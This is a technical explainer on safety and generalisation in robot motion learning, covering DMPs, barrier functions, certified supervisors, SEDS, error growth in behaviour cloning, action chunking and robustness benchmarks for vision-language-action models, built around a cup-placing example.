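Suppose a camera error puts the goal 5 mm below the surface of the coaster. The planned motion ends there, so the controller keeps pushing after the coaster stops the cup. If the controller behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre, it presses with 2.5 newtons. With the same plan and a stiffness of 20,000 newtons per metre, it presses with 100 newtons, which may break the cup.

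The stiffness of the spring in a DMP, α_zβ_z, does not affect how soft the arm is to touch, because the spring is part of the equation that computes the planned motion.

Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, explain why safety during contact depends on more than position. Motion and force become coupled, and the equations of motion change abruptly when an object touches, sticks or slides, so a safety proof for free movement often no longer applies. They describe limits on the size of a force, how fast it rises and the total impulse. Impedance control is one way to keep forces low. It makes the arm respond to contact like a spring and damper with chosen stiffness and damping.

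Their survey does not count ordinary pick-and-place as contact-rich, because the hand's grip on the object stays fixed. Setting down a cup is therefore an easy case. Wiping the coaster would be much harder, because the robot would need to control the force throughout the movement.

### Barrier functions

The usual tool for proving that a system stays out of a forbidden set is a barrier function. It is a function h of the system's state that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. The system must also satisfy

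dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. (The general definition allows other increasing functions of h in place of αh.) Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly. As it approaches zero, it has to fall more slowly, and at zero it cannot fall at all.

For the cup, let h be its height above its resting place on the coaster, h = y − 0.12, and suppose the robot can set the vertical speed u directly. The condition becomes u ≥ −αh. With α = 5, the cup may descend at up to 0.5 m/s when it is 10 cm above the coaster, and at up to 5 cm/s when it is 1 cm above. If the plan calls for a steady descent at 0.5 m/s, a filter that changes the command as little as possible leaves it alone for heights above 10 cm, and then replaces it with −5h. From there the height follows

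h(t) = 0.10e^(−5t),

which is 0.7 mm after one second and never negative. A DMP with a goal below the table would have driven the cup downwards. The filter overrides it, provided that the height in h comes from a different source than the wrong goal. If both come from the same mistaken camera reading, the filter protects a surface that isn't there.

With more dimensions, a computer solves a small optimisation problem at every control step to find the smallest change to the command. *DODGER* (2026), which presents a robot navigation method, states that safety among moving obstacles depends on relative position and relative velocity together.

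The example ignored limits on the robot's acceleration. The filter requires an upward acceleration of 2.5 m/s² as it starts to slow the cup. If the arm can manage only 2 m/s², α has to be reduced to 4, so that braking begins at 12.5 cm. If the cup is already descending at 0.5 m/s when it is 5 cm above the coaster, no permitted command will stop it in time, because braking takes 6.25 cm. The cup is in the safe set, since h is positive, but it cannot stay there, so a sound barrier function has to include the braking distance. *Learning Safety for Obstacle Avoidance via Control Barrier Functions* (2025) notes this conflict between the limits on a robot's commands and the safety constraint, which can leave the optimisation problem without a solution.

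A filter can also keep the robot safe but prevent it from reaching its goal. If the bottle stands directly between the cup and the coaster, the smallest safe change to the command may be to halt in front of the bottle, and the cup stays there. *No Undesirable Equilibria, No Collisions* (2025) proves that its method avoids obstacles and reaches the goal under several conditions. The obstacles must be star-shaped, meaning that some point inside has a clear straight line to every part of the surface. The robot must not start exactly in line with the obstacle and the goal, with the obstacle in between. A permitted command must also exist at every moment.

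In *SafeDMPs*, Tiwari, Nath and Prakash (2026) give DMPs a guarantee of this kind for both fixed and moving obstacles. They consider optimisation at every step too slow for fast control loops, so they replace it with a formula that keeps the motion inside a safe region that changes over time.

### Guarantees for learned motion

Three recent methods add guarantees to motions learned from demonstrations as a rule ẋ = f(x), where the planned velocity depends on the current position rather than on a phase.

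Binny, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Stable Neural Network Dynamical Systems for Robot Motion Planning*, train three neural networks together. The first, f, defines the motion. The second, V, acts like the height of a bowl with the goal at the bottom, and must decrease along every motion. The third, B, is a barrier function with the opposite sign from h. It must be zero or negative at the starting points, positive inside the obstacles, and not increasing along the motion near the boundary. The program searches random points for violations, adds them to the training data and trains again until it finds none. A final check on fresh random points then establishes, with at least 99% confidence, that at least 99% of the points in the workspace satisfy all the conditions.

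This is weaker than a proof that the robot never collides. The remaining 1% of points could form one patch beside an obstacle, a tenth as wide as a square workspace. A motion passes through many points, so its chance of entering that patch may be well above 1%. The obstacles must stay where they were during training, and the region from which the motion is sure to reach the goal is unknown.

Binny and colleagues tested their network-based method on eight handwriting shapes in two dimensions, a C-shaped motion in three, and demonstrations on a real arm with three obstacles added around the intended path. They compared it with an earlier method that uses polynomials, which gave no satisfactory result for two shapes whose demonstrations were unsafe. On the other six, the networks followed the demonstrations more closely than the polynomials in four cases and less closely in two. The polynomial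 method, however, gives an absolute guarantee of stability from every starting point. When the robot drew the shapes with a pen, the learned motion controlled only the two directions across the paper, while a separate impedance controller kept the pen from pressing too hard.

Pathak, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025), in *A Robust Task-Level Control Architecture for Learned Dynamical Systems*, address the difference between the planned motion and the robot's actual motion. Their controller continually predicts the hand's motion, attributes the prediction error to a disturbance, and subtracts an estimate of that disturbance from the next command. They prove that the hand then stays within a known distance of the planned path.

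The theorem's main assumptions are that the planned velocities are bounded and vary smoothly within a limited operating region, that the basic controller would return the hand to the path exponentially if there were no disturbances, and that the disturbance is bounded and does not change too sharply from place to place. The controller must also sample fast enough.

Pathak and colleagues tested their method in simulation, on handwriting shapes. They reported tracking error as a fraction of the error of the learned motion without extra control. When the robot followed its commands imperfectly, this fraction was 0.20 to 0.24 with their method on one dataset, compared with 0.63 to 0.71 with the basic controller alone. On a second dataset, the results ranged from 0.04 to 0.54.

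A planner can use the tube's radius to decide how much room to leave around obstacles, though the tube itself does not keep the robot away from them. If the radius is 2 cm, the planner has to keep the centres of the cup and the ball 11 cm apart instead of 9.

*Learning from Demonstrations Meets Symbolic Control* (Kumar, Anand and colleagues, 2026) leaves the learned motion unchanged and adds a supervisor. Before the robot moves, a program divides the possible positions and velocities of the hand into cells. For each cell and each permitted acceleration, it computes every cell the hand could end up in, allowing for bounded disturbances. It then finds all the cells from which some choice of accelerations is certain to bring the hand to the goal without a collision. While the robot moves, the supervisor checks whether the next command keeps the hand within those cells. If not, it picks a certified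 acceleration from the stored table, preferring one that stays close to the learned motion. The guarantee does not depend on how, or how well, the robot learned the motion.

The 300 simulated trials on a robot arm covered ten handwriting shapes and three learning methods, and 217 of the trials included fixed obstacles. The comparison method filtered commands with a barrier function and a stability condition.

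| Share of 300 trials | Supervisor | Barrier-function filter |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal successfully | 95.67% | 65.67% |
| Collided | 0% | 18% |
| Exceeded the acceleration limit | 0% | 43.33% |
| Returned to the learned path after a deviation | 93.33% | 53.33% |

Kumar and colleagues allowed the filter to relax its safety constraint so that the optimisation stayed solvable, and they used the settings from the filter's original paper. A filter that can relax this constraint does not guarantee safety, so the collisions do not show that barrier functions fail.

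The supervisor's own failures came mainly from running out of time and from joint limits. Its cells describe only the hand's position and velocity, so a certified movement can still require a joint to turn past its limit, as with the two-link arm above.

On a real arm, the supervisor brought the robot's hand to within 10 mm of the goal after people had pushed it off course. The moving obstacle in that experiment existed only in the computer, so its position was known exactly. The robot requested an updated safety plan every 0.4 seconds, during which a person's hand moving at 1 m/s would travel 40 cm.

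### What the guarantees depend on

Kumar and colleagues state five conditions for their guarantee. The cells must cover everything the hand could do under the assumed disturbances, and must represent the safe region and the goal correctly. The arm's actual acceleration must stay close enough to the commanded acceleration. The map of obstacles must match the real surroundings to within the safety margin, and that margin must be large enough for the hand and its tool. With moving obstacles, the computer must also find a new plan every time, and the surroundings must not change faster than it can update. If it finds no plan, the robot may continue with an uncertified command.

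Someone still has to establish that the conditions hold, but this is much easier than establishing directly that the robot is safe. An engineer can measure how far the arm's acceleration differs from the commanded acceleration, how large the cup is and how long an update takes, and can widen the margin accordingly.

A DMP by itself does not meet the fourth condition, because its equations contain no joint limits, torques or contact forces, and the obstacle term guarantees that the arm will reach the goal but not that it will avoid the obstacles. Its advantage is that when the goal and obstacles are fixed, a computer can work out the whole path in advance and check it against the joint limits and a map of the table. The supervisor would protect a motion from a neural network just as well, so that protection is no reason to prefer a DMP. In both cases the guarantee holds only if the model of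 the robot and table is accurate. If the cameras miss a wine glass beside the coaster, the arm can knock it over while following a certified path.

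## Policies that react to the robot's state, and how their errors grow

Suppose someone bumps the arm just after the cup has cleared the edge of the tray, and the cup ends up low and in front of the edge again. A plain DMP's phase advances regardless of the bump, and its planned path is already descending on the far side, so the controller pulls the cup straight towards that path and into the edge. A policy that reads the cup's position at every step could lift it over the edge again.

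A state-driven policy computes its commands from the robot's current state, without a phase. The simplest kind is a rule ṗ = f(p), like the learned motions in the previous section, where the velocity depends only on the position p. Many neural-network policies work similarly, with camera images in place of p. A small mistake in one command changes the robot's next position and therefore the policy's next input, which can lead to a larger mistake.

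### How a small error grows

Let e be the robot's distance from the demonstrated path in metres, and suppose that the policy adds a new error of 1 mm at every step. If the policy and the robot together multiply the existing error by a, then

e_next = a·e + 0.001.

The multiplier a depends on how the policy moves the robot when it is off the path. If a step brings the robot back by a tenth of its distance from the path, a is 0.9, and if the step takes it a tenth further away, a is 1.1.

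| Multiplier | Error after 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.007 m | 0.010 m | 0.010 m |
| 1.0 | 0.010 m | 0.050 m | 0.100 m |
| 1.1 | 0.016 m | 1.16 m | 138 m |

The last figure only means that the robot left the table long ago and a constant multiplier no longer describes its error. But after ten steps, the three policies are still within a centimetre of each other, so a short test would hardly distinguish them.

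Demonstrations may also fail to distinguish a policy that returns the robot to the demonstrated path from one that drives it away. On the path, e is zero and both policies give the same commands, so if the person never left the path, both fit the recordings equally well.

### A state-driven policy that always arrives

One solution is to build convergence into the policy. Khansari-Zadeh and Billard (2011), in *Learning Stable Nonlinear Dynamical Systems With Gaussian Mixture Models*, did this with a method called the Stable Estimator of Dynamical Systems (SEDS). It collects the positions and velocities from several demonstrations and fits a mixture of Gaussians to them, which describes the velocities that went with each position. The expected velocity at a new position is then

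ṗ = Σₖ hₖ(p)(Aₖp + bₖ).

Each Gaussian contributes a linear rule with a matrix Aₖ and a vector bₖ. The weights hₖ(p) are positive and sum to one, and the Gaussians that best account for the position p get the largest weights.

Nothing so far makes the motion stop at the target p\*. In a two-dimensional example, Khansari-Zadeh and Billard fitted three standard regression methods to three demonstrations without any constraint, and all three produced motions that stopped in the wrong place. With Gaussian process regression, motions reached the target only if they started in a narrow area around the demonstrations.

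SEDS therefore fits the mixture under two constraints, which must hold for every k:

bₖ = −Aₖp\*, and Aₖ + Aₖᵀ is negative definite.

The first constraint makes every linear rule give zero velocity at the target. The second makes every rule reduce the distance to it. To see this, take V = ½‖p − p\*‖², half the squared distance. Its rate of change is

dV/dt = Σₖ hₖ(p)(p − p\*)ᵀAₖ(p − p\*),

and every term is negative unless p is already at the target. The motion therefore converges from every starting point.

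Making each linear rule stable by itself would not guarantee a stable blend. Khansari-Zadeh and Billard give an example with two matrices, one with rows (−1, −10) and (1, −1), the other with rows (−1, 1) and (−10, −1). The motion under each matrix alone spirals in to the target, but under a blend whose weights vary with position it can spiral outwards. The second constraint rules out both matrices, because Aₖ + Aₖᵀ has a positive eigenvalue of 7 in each case.

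The proof also shows that SEDS can only produce motions in which the distance to the target shrinks at every moment. The cup starts 0.40 m from its goal. If the person lifts it straight up to 0.25 m before moving it sideways, the distance first grows to 0.42 m, so SEDS cannot reproduce that motion exactly, however many demonstrations it gets. An arc that moves sideways while it rises causes no difficulty. Khansari-Zadeh and Billard acknowledge that their conditions might be too strict for some complex motions.

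A path that crosses itself is also a problem, because f gives only one velocity at the crossing point. The humanoid robot iCub learned a loop after velocity was added to the state, so that the rule produced accelerations instead. This took five demonstrations and seven Gaussians.

In other experiments, an industrial arm learned to put blocks into a container from six demonstrations. It also learned to place a saucer on a tray and a cup on the saucer, with four demonstrations for each task. When the target moved during the motion, the arm changed course immediately. SEDS measures positions relative to the target, so f does not have to change when it moves.

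The block task also exposed a weakness. When the arm started to the left of the container, it went around it and approached from the right. Khansari-Zadeh and Billard explain that the demonstrations contained no information about the left side, and that inference far from the demonstrations is "not reliable". After more demonstrations on the left, the arm took a sensible path.

Moving the coaster can cause the same problem. Because SEDS measures position from the target, moving the coaster 0.80 m further away is equivalent to starting the cup 0.80 m further back. If nobody demonstrated a start that far away, the cup will still arrive, but the demonstrations provide little information about its route.

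### What each method gives up

Ijspeert and colleagues discuss an earlier version of this approach in their 2013 review and grant that a policy based on observable states can learn much richer behaviour than a DMP, with different motions in different regions. Khansari-Zadeh and Billard show this with a single SEDS model that approaches its target along an arc, a wave or a straight line, depending on which side it starts from.

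The review also lists drawbacks. The fit is a nonconvex optimisation, so it may not find the best solution, whereas a DMP needs only a single pass through the data. The right number of Gaussians may be hard to determine, and the method needs much more data, spread over the whole space. How it generalises where data are sparse is "not entirely predictable". DMPs work well with many joints but can represent less.

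The two groups were promoting rival methods, but they largely agree on when to use each. Khansari-Zadeh and Billard recommend a DMP for a motion that depends on timing and has only one demonstration, and SEDS for a motion that does not depend on timing and has several.

The objection about predictability is only partly right, because once SEDS has learned f, an engineer can simulate the motion from any chosen start before the robot moves. But SEDS has no formula like the DMP's scaling law, which covers every new goal at once. The engineer has to test starting points one by one, and could miss a detour like the one around the container if it begins between two of them. SEDS therefore meets the first of the five conditions as well as a DMP does, but the second less fully.

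### Cloning without a stability constraint

Ordinary behaviour cloning has no constraint of this kind. Training only brings the policy's actions close to the demonstrated ones. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that a low imitation error does not guarantee success when the robot runs the policy, because success also depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states the robot reaches.

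An early analysis by Ross and Bagnell from 2010 suggested that the damage was limited. As *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) summarises it, the expected cost grows with the square of the task length T. The reasoning is simple. Suppose the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε at each step, and one wrong action can spoil every step that remains. The expected number of spoiled steps is then at most

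ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) ≈ εT²/2.

With ε = 0.001, this gives about 1.3 spoiled steps in a task of 50 and 5 in a task of 100.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, explain why this bound is little use for a robot arm. It counts each action as either right or wrong, which makes sense for a chess move. But if the demonstrated speed is 0.3 m/s and the policy outputs 0.3001 m/s, the action counts as wrong. A policy fitted to finite data will almost never match a continuous action exactly, so ε is close to 1 and the bound guarantees nothing.

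Their own theorems use the size of the errors. The robot's state s changes according to s_next = F(s, u), where u is the command and the learner does not know F. A smooth, deterministic expert gives n demonstrations of H steps each, and the learner cannot practise or ask for more demonstrations. The learner's training error measures how far its actions are from the expert's in the states the expert visited. Its execution error is the extra cost when it controls the robot itself.

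They also assume a very strong kind of stability, closely related to contraction. For any two runs with different starts and commands,

‖s_{t+1} − s′_{t+1}‖ ≤ Cρᵗ‖s₁ − s′₁‖ + Σₖ Cρ^{t−k}‖uₖ − u′ₖ‖, with ρ < 1.

In the main theorem, the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both for the system alone and for the system under the expert's control.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that small mistakes need not die away. Their main result concerns "simple" policies, which are smooth, depend only on the current state, and have the same amount and kind of randomness, if any, in every state. For some tasks, the training error can be as small as ε, up to a constant, but every method that produces simple policies has a worst-case execution error of at least about 1.05^H·ε over H steps, until it reaches a ceiling. The factor 1.05^H is about 11 for 50 steps and 17,000 for 200.

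If the system is unstable without the expert, the factor becomes 2^H, and no kind of policy avoids it. An error of 0.001 could then grow to about 1 in ten steps.

These worst-case results prove that such tasks exist, but not that placing a cup is one of them. They also depend on the learner not knowing F. A learner that knew how the robot responds could avoid the problem by considering only policies that keep the robot stable.

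### Two systems with identical demonstrations

The proof relies on two systems that a learner cannot tell apart. Each has a state with two coordinates, s₁ and s₂. With one choice of constants, the first system is

s₁ → 1.4s₁ + 0.6s₂ + u₁, s₂ → −0.6s₁ + 0.2s₂ + u₂,

and the second is

s₁ → −0.9s₁ + 0.6s₂ + u₁, s₂ → 0.2s₂ + u₂.

Without commands, both systems settle to zero. In the first, s₁ would grow on its own, but its coupling with s₂ brings it back.

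Suppose that every demonstration starts with s₁ = 0. Each system has its own expert, but when s₁ = 0 both experts give the command u₁ = −0.6s₂ and u₂ = 0. This keeps s₁ at zero, so the recordings from the two systems are identical.

Copying this command cancels the term 0.6s₂, which was what kept the first system stable. The coordinate s₁ is now on its own. If the learner's policy responds to s₁ with an extra command a·s₁, an error in s₁ is multiplied at each step by

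1.4 + a in the first system, and −0.9 + a in the second.

Errors shrink only if the multiplier lies between −1 and 1. The two multipliers are always 2.3 apart, so at least one lies outside that range. The best compromise is a = −0.25, which gives multipliers of 1.15 and −1.15. An error of 0.001 then exceeds 1 after 50 steps. The experts avoid this problem because each is designed for one known system, with a set to make that system's multiplier zero.

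The full construction also needs something to push s₁ away from zero. Simchowitz and colleagues add a second region, where the learner has to estimate a curved function from finite data. The estimation error moves s₁ slightly off zero, which starts the multiplication.

They also simulated a task of this kind. As training went on, the cloned policy's error on held-out demonstrations fell while its error in execution rose. Random commands, and no commands at all, led to larger errors at first but did better than every learned policy in the long run. The cost measured only drift in one direction, and a stable system drifts very little if left alone, so a robot that did nothing would score well without completing a task such as delivering a cup.

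### Spreading the demonstrations

In the two-system example, the learner could tell which system it was dealing with from a few demonstrations with s₁ away from zero. Simchowitz and colleagues prove more generally that the execution error of plain cloning grows only in proportion to H if the demonstrated states are spread smoothly enough around the path, the training error is small and the policies are smooth. This holds even if the system is unstable without the expert.

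Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, describe a way to get such data without having the expert return later to correct the learned policy. They add noise to the expert's commands as the robot carries them out, but record the original commands. The noise pushes the robot off the path, and the recording shows how the expert brings it back. Some demonstrations have to stay free of noise, because noise also shifts the average path.

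### Randomness and action chunks

A policy also falls outside the main theorem if it is not simple. A diffusion policy is a neural network that turns random noise into an action over several steps, so it can produce very different actions from the same observation. To see how randomness could help, suppose that an error s becomes either ρs + u or −ρs + u, where ρ is greater than 1 and the sign is unknown. A policy that picks u = ρs or u = −ρs with equal probability has a one-in-two chance of removing the error at each step, so after ten steps an error remains in about one run in a thousand.

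In that one run, however, the error has doubled at every step on top of its growth by ρ. This may be acceptable on average, but not if the robot breaks the cup in that run. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that, in their construction, even the error of smooth random policies either grows exponentially or falls more slowly than the training error as the data increase. In their simulation, a diffusion policy did better than plain cloning.

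Adding action chunks improved the simulated policy further. An action chunk is a sequence of actions that a policy predicts from one observation, and the robot carries out some or all of it before the next observation. With chunks of four or eight actions, the policy's errors did not grow exponentially.

Zhang and colleagues prove that chunks can remove the error's dependence on task length. If the system is stable without feedback from the policy, and the chunks are long enough, the execution error is at most a constant times the training error. For example, if the policy's reaction triples a deviation each time it reads the state, and the robot's own dynamics shrink the deviation by 10% per step in between, a chunk of 11 steps leaves it at 3 × 0.9¹¹ = 0.94 times its former size. A policy that multiplied the deviation by ten would need chunks of 22 steps. Predicting a long chunk but executing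 only its first action does not help in this theorem, because the policy still reacts at every step.

Zhang and colleagues warn that chunking depends on a stable system. Robot arms often meet this requirement because the policy outputs target positions and a separate controller tracks them. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* analyses how the controller's gains change the way prediction errors spread.

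### Do chunks work because they stop errors from growing?

Two studies from August 2026 suggest that this is only part of the reason. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) compares chunks with delayed policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from k steps earlier. It proves the same bound for both, with errors growing by a factor of (k + 1)^(H/k) over H steps, against 2^H in the worst case for a policy that uses the current state. For 50 steps and k = 10, these factors are about 160,000 and 10¹⁵. Neither is useful as a forecast, but the comparison helps explain the benefit of chunking, because older observations come from a time when less error had built up. If the arm reaches each commanded position almost at once, the worst-case growth for the current-state policy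 is only about H².

In simulation, delayed actions often worked as well as chunks. Over a set of 90 tasks, the success rate was 69% for single actions, 89% for chunks and 94% for delayed actions. On a harder task, hanging up a tool, chunks succeeded 75% of the time and delayed actions 52%. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the advantage of chunks on this task to how a chunked policy combines predictions from observations made at different times.

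They also found a problem mostly unrelated to growing errors. People opening a drawer paused at the handle before pulling. A policy whose only input is the current state has no record of how long the robot has been waiting, so at each step it moves with some probability and otherwise waits.

Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, tested this explanation by replacing the human demonstrators with programs that had essentially no memory. In all four simulated tasks, the best policy then took a new observation after every action. With human demonstrators, chunks of intermediate length were best. On a furniture assembly task, growing errors had a large effect on the best chunk length with 100 demonstrations, but a modest one with 200 or more. Policies with a longer memory could react quickly and still do well. The best succeeded in 93.2% of trials,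 compared with 90.6% for the best chunked policy with a short memory.

This conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' finding that chunks helped with tool hanging even when the demonstrator had no memory. Zeng and colleagues suspect that Zhang's experiment used too few demonstrations, or that discarding the demonstrator's failures made the remaining data depend on the past. Neither explanation has been tested directly yet. The theorems still hold, but for a position-controlled arm with a few hundred demonstrations, a lack of memory may do more harm than exponential error growth.

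### The same problem for a DMP

A plain DMP avoids this feedback because it computes its reference trajectory without using the robot's actual position. An error in the learned force passes through a damped spring, which limits its effect. As calculated earlier, a constant error of 1 m/s² shifts the cup's planned position by 6.4 mm, however long the task lasts. The phase also keeps track of progress through the movement, so a pause at a drawer handle lasts as long in the copy as in the demonstration. In effect, a DMP plans the whole task as a single action chunk, which a controller then tracks.

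Some of the feedback returns when a camera supplies the goal. Suppose the camera is on the robot's hand, and its estimate of the coaster's position is off by a fixed 5 mm plus a fraction b of the hand's distance from the coaster. The hand comes to rest where its distance e equals that error, so

e = 5 mm/(1 − b).

For b = 0.5, the cup ends up 10 mm from its place. If b reaches 1, the estimated goal moves away as fast as the hand approaches it, and the guarantee of arrival no longer applies.

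Without such signals, a DMP does not respond to most of the scene. In one of Zeng and colleagues' experiments, a two-armed robot had to tip a bottle until a single pill fell out, then set the bottle upright. A policy that observes the scene often can stop tipping as soon as the pill drops. A DMP would tip the bottle for as long as the demonstration did, however many pills fell. An engineer could add a sensor signal that ends the tipping, but would have to know beforehand that the number of pills matters.

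## How the goal is chosen, and what large robot policies do when objects move

A DMP's goal is only g, a position that something else supplies, rather than a purpose like that of a person who sets down a cup to serve a guest. If the vision system misidentifies a green saucer as the green coaster, the plan converges to the saucer just as reliably. The outcome therefore depends on whatever sets g and picks the primitive.

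People did much of this work in the experiments of Pastor and colleagues, although a vision program located the objects by colour in the coaster task. The researchers suggested describing what each primitive requires and changes so that a planning program could find a sequence of primitives, but they left this to future work.

### Learning perception, goal and motion together

A vision-language-action model (VLA) makes all these choices in one system, mapping camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup on the coaster" directly to the robot's next actions. Developers usually start with a network already trained on images and text, then train it on demonstrations from many robots, and finally on a smaller set for the task at hand. Researchers often compare new models with OpenVLA, which has 7.5 billion parameters, and with π0 and its successor π0.5, which have 3.3 billion each. None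 of them has a variable corresponding to g, so an engineer cannot simply read off where the motion should end.

LIBERO is a standard simulated test for large robot policies. It has 130 tasks with 50 human demonstrations of each, and recent models succeed in well over 90% of trials on its four evaluation suites. But the test uses the same tasks as training, with the objects starting in almost the same places.

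In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) varied the objects' appearance, their starting positions, the wording of the instruction, the task and the surroundings, one at a time. OpenVLA and π0, which had scored above 90% on the original tasks, fell to 0% when objects changed places. π0.5 still scored 38% in one suite.

In one task, the robot was instructed to put the salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers replaced the dressing with alphabet soup, the robot grasped the soup. When they removed the dressing, it still closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", it made almost the same motion as before.

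In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change: object layout, camera vipoint, the robot's starting pose, the wording of instructions, lighting, background and sensor noise. Some models' success rates fell from about 95% to below 30%. The table gives the success rates of three models under five of the changes. OpenVLA-OFT is a later version of OpenVLA.

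| Model | Original | Camera | Starting pose | Layout | Wording | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 70.4% | 61.0% | 78.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 77.1% | 81.5% | 92.4% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 34.3% | 71.8% | 80.0% |

Fei and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT seems to cope well with new wording because it hardly uses the instruction. When the instruction was blank, the model's success barely changed on one suite and dropped sharply only on long tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to fetch the original object.

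π0 scores 70% on new layouts here and 0% on new positions in LIBERO-PRO. The two tests make different changes. The layout category in LIBERO-Plus includes scenes that only gain extra objects, which hardly affected π0, whereas the position test in LIBERO-PRO makes objects exchange places.

The zero scores for changed tasks in LIBERO-PRO need more caution. Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, point out that the benchmark's task loader takes the instruction from the file name, which stays the same when the task changes, so the robot receives the old instruction but is scored on the new goal. They cite a re-evaluation in which π0.5 rose from 4% to 26% on changed tasks once it received the right instruction. The position test does not have this flaw, because it changes neither the task nor its instruction.

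### Varied positions and explicit positions

Singh and Kanjilal attribute the collapse to training data in which each object is always in nearly the same place. A policy can fit 50 demonstrations with nearly the same layout without using the object's position. They therefore changed both the data and the policy's input.

For the data, they cut each demonstration into phases, such as approaching or grasping, and linked each phase to an object. Let T_o be the object's pose (its position and orientation) in the demonstration, T̃_o its pose in the new scene, and T_e the gripper's demonstrated pose at some moment. The gripper's new pose is

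T̃_e = T̃_o T_o⁻¹ T_e.

The gripper repeats the same motion relative to the object, wherever the object has been moved. Singh and Kanjilal simulated every new trajectory and discarded the failures, which left 132,610 for training. They also trained a separate vision component that gives the policy a list of the objects and their positions, with a median position error under 3 mm.

The resulting policy, RageVLA, has only 0.21 billion parameters. It averages 72% over all of LIBERO-PRO, against 53% for π0.5. OpenVLA averages 52% even though it fails every test with moved objects or changed tasks, so the average is a poor measure of how well a policy handles those changes. On moved objects alone, RageVLA scores 59% and π0.5 scores 21%.

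Singh and Kanjilal also tested pickups after shifting the object measured distances along one axis of the table, with 200 trials at each distance.

| Shift | RageVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 100% |
| 7 cm | 98.0% | 91.0% |
| 14 cm | 88.0% | 59.5% |
| 21 cm | 90.5% | 39.5% |
| 28 cm | 86.5% | 10.5% |

Along the other axis, RageVLA did worse at 28 cm, succeeding in 49.5% of trials, although a tenth of the trials were impossible because the benchmark had moved the basket off the table.

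In another test, each object on the list had the position of a different object, while the camera images were unchanged. Success in the original layouts fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. RageVLA moves to the listed position even when it is wrong, much as a DMP moves to a wrong g.

When Singh and Kanjilal removed the list instead, RageVLA still succeeded in 69% of trials in which objects had exchanged places, compared with 19.5% for π0.5. This suggests that much of the improvement came from the varied data, though the policy still had information about what lay under the gripper. They did not train a version with only one of the two changes, so it is unknown how much each contributed. All their results come from simulation, and the vision component recognises only LIBERO's objects.

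*HABILIS Brain 0* (2026) reports that even a policy trained on the standard LIBERO demonstrations scores only 18% when objects are moved, compared with 93% when instructions are reworded.

### Physical robots

Moving objects to new positions also lowers success rates on real robots. *H-VLA* (2026) compares five models on three tasks with an Agilex robot. π0 succeeded in 83% of trials with objects in familiar positions but in only 31% with objects in new ones. π0.5 also scored 31% with new positions. The paper's own model, H-VLA, fell only from 93% to 83%. It uses one model to predict key actions and another to plan the motion, which is similar to setting the goal g and then running a DMP.

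*WLA³* (2026) reports a better result for π0.5. On six tasks with an AgiBot G1 robot, π0.5 averaged about 66% under new placements, lighting and backgrounds, while WLA³ averaged 81.9%. The robots, tasks and changes differ from those in the H-VLA tests, so neither paper's result for π0.5 measures how well it handles new scenes in general.

Broader training can help without an explicit list of positions. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) compares VLAct, a model given an extra round of pre-training, with a baseline that did not get it. On short single-arm tasks like those in training, VLAct succeeded in 92.5% of trials and the baseline in 77.5%. The baseline often froze when a cube started in a place that the training data covered poorly. The scores were 90% and 65% when the robot had to put a new object in a cup. Each task had only ten trials, so the individual scores are rough.

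A robot may succeed at a task but move in a way people don't expect. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) examines only the successful motions of several VLAs in simulation. Under changed conditions, π0.5's successful motions took 22.5% longer and involved 37.8% more gripper movement. For another model, VLANeXt, the increases were 4.2% and 2.5%. A success rate is therefore little evidence of whether the second of the five conditions holds, that someone knows in advance how the motion will change.

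### Which object the person meant

A robot can find every object on the table and still pick the wrong one. *ManipScope* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 48 simulated scenes. It evaluated twelve policies, trained on demonstrations from another benchmark, RoboTwin 2.0, on new combinations of familiar skills. In eleven scenes where the robot had to choose among objects, it moved an object it hadn't been asked to move in 84.6% of the failed trials.

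Li and colleagues then repeated each starting scene, naming a different candidate object in the instruction each time. A policy passed a scene only if it went for the named object every time. Ten of the policies passed in 3.9% of 1,000 scenes, compared with 16% expected by chance. They did worse than chance because they tended to prefer the same object whichever one was named. With two candidates, a robot that picks at random follows both instructions a quarter of the time, while one that always picks the red block never follows both. An agent based on the language model GPT-6 passed in 88% of scenes, so the instructions were clear enough to follow.

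The same failure appeared on unmodified training tasks, and a lack of manipulation skill did not explain it. A better explanation is that the demonstrations for each of the RoboTwin block tasks behind these scenes have one fixed goal, so the policy never needs the instruction to tell one object from another. But two policies trained on the same data did follow instructions about colour, so the data cannot be the whole cause.

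*MESA* (2026), another simulated benchmark, has more favourable results. Policies built on vision-language models followed instructions well, and those trained from scratch did worse. Moving objects to new positions still generally lowered success. Whether a VLA follows its instructions evidently depends on the model and its training.

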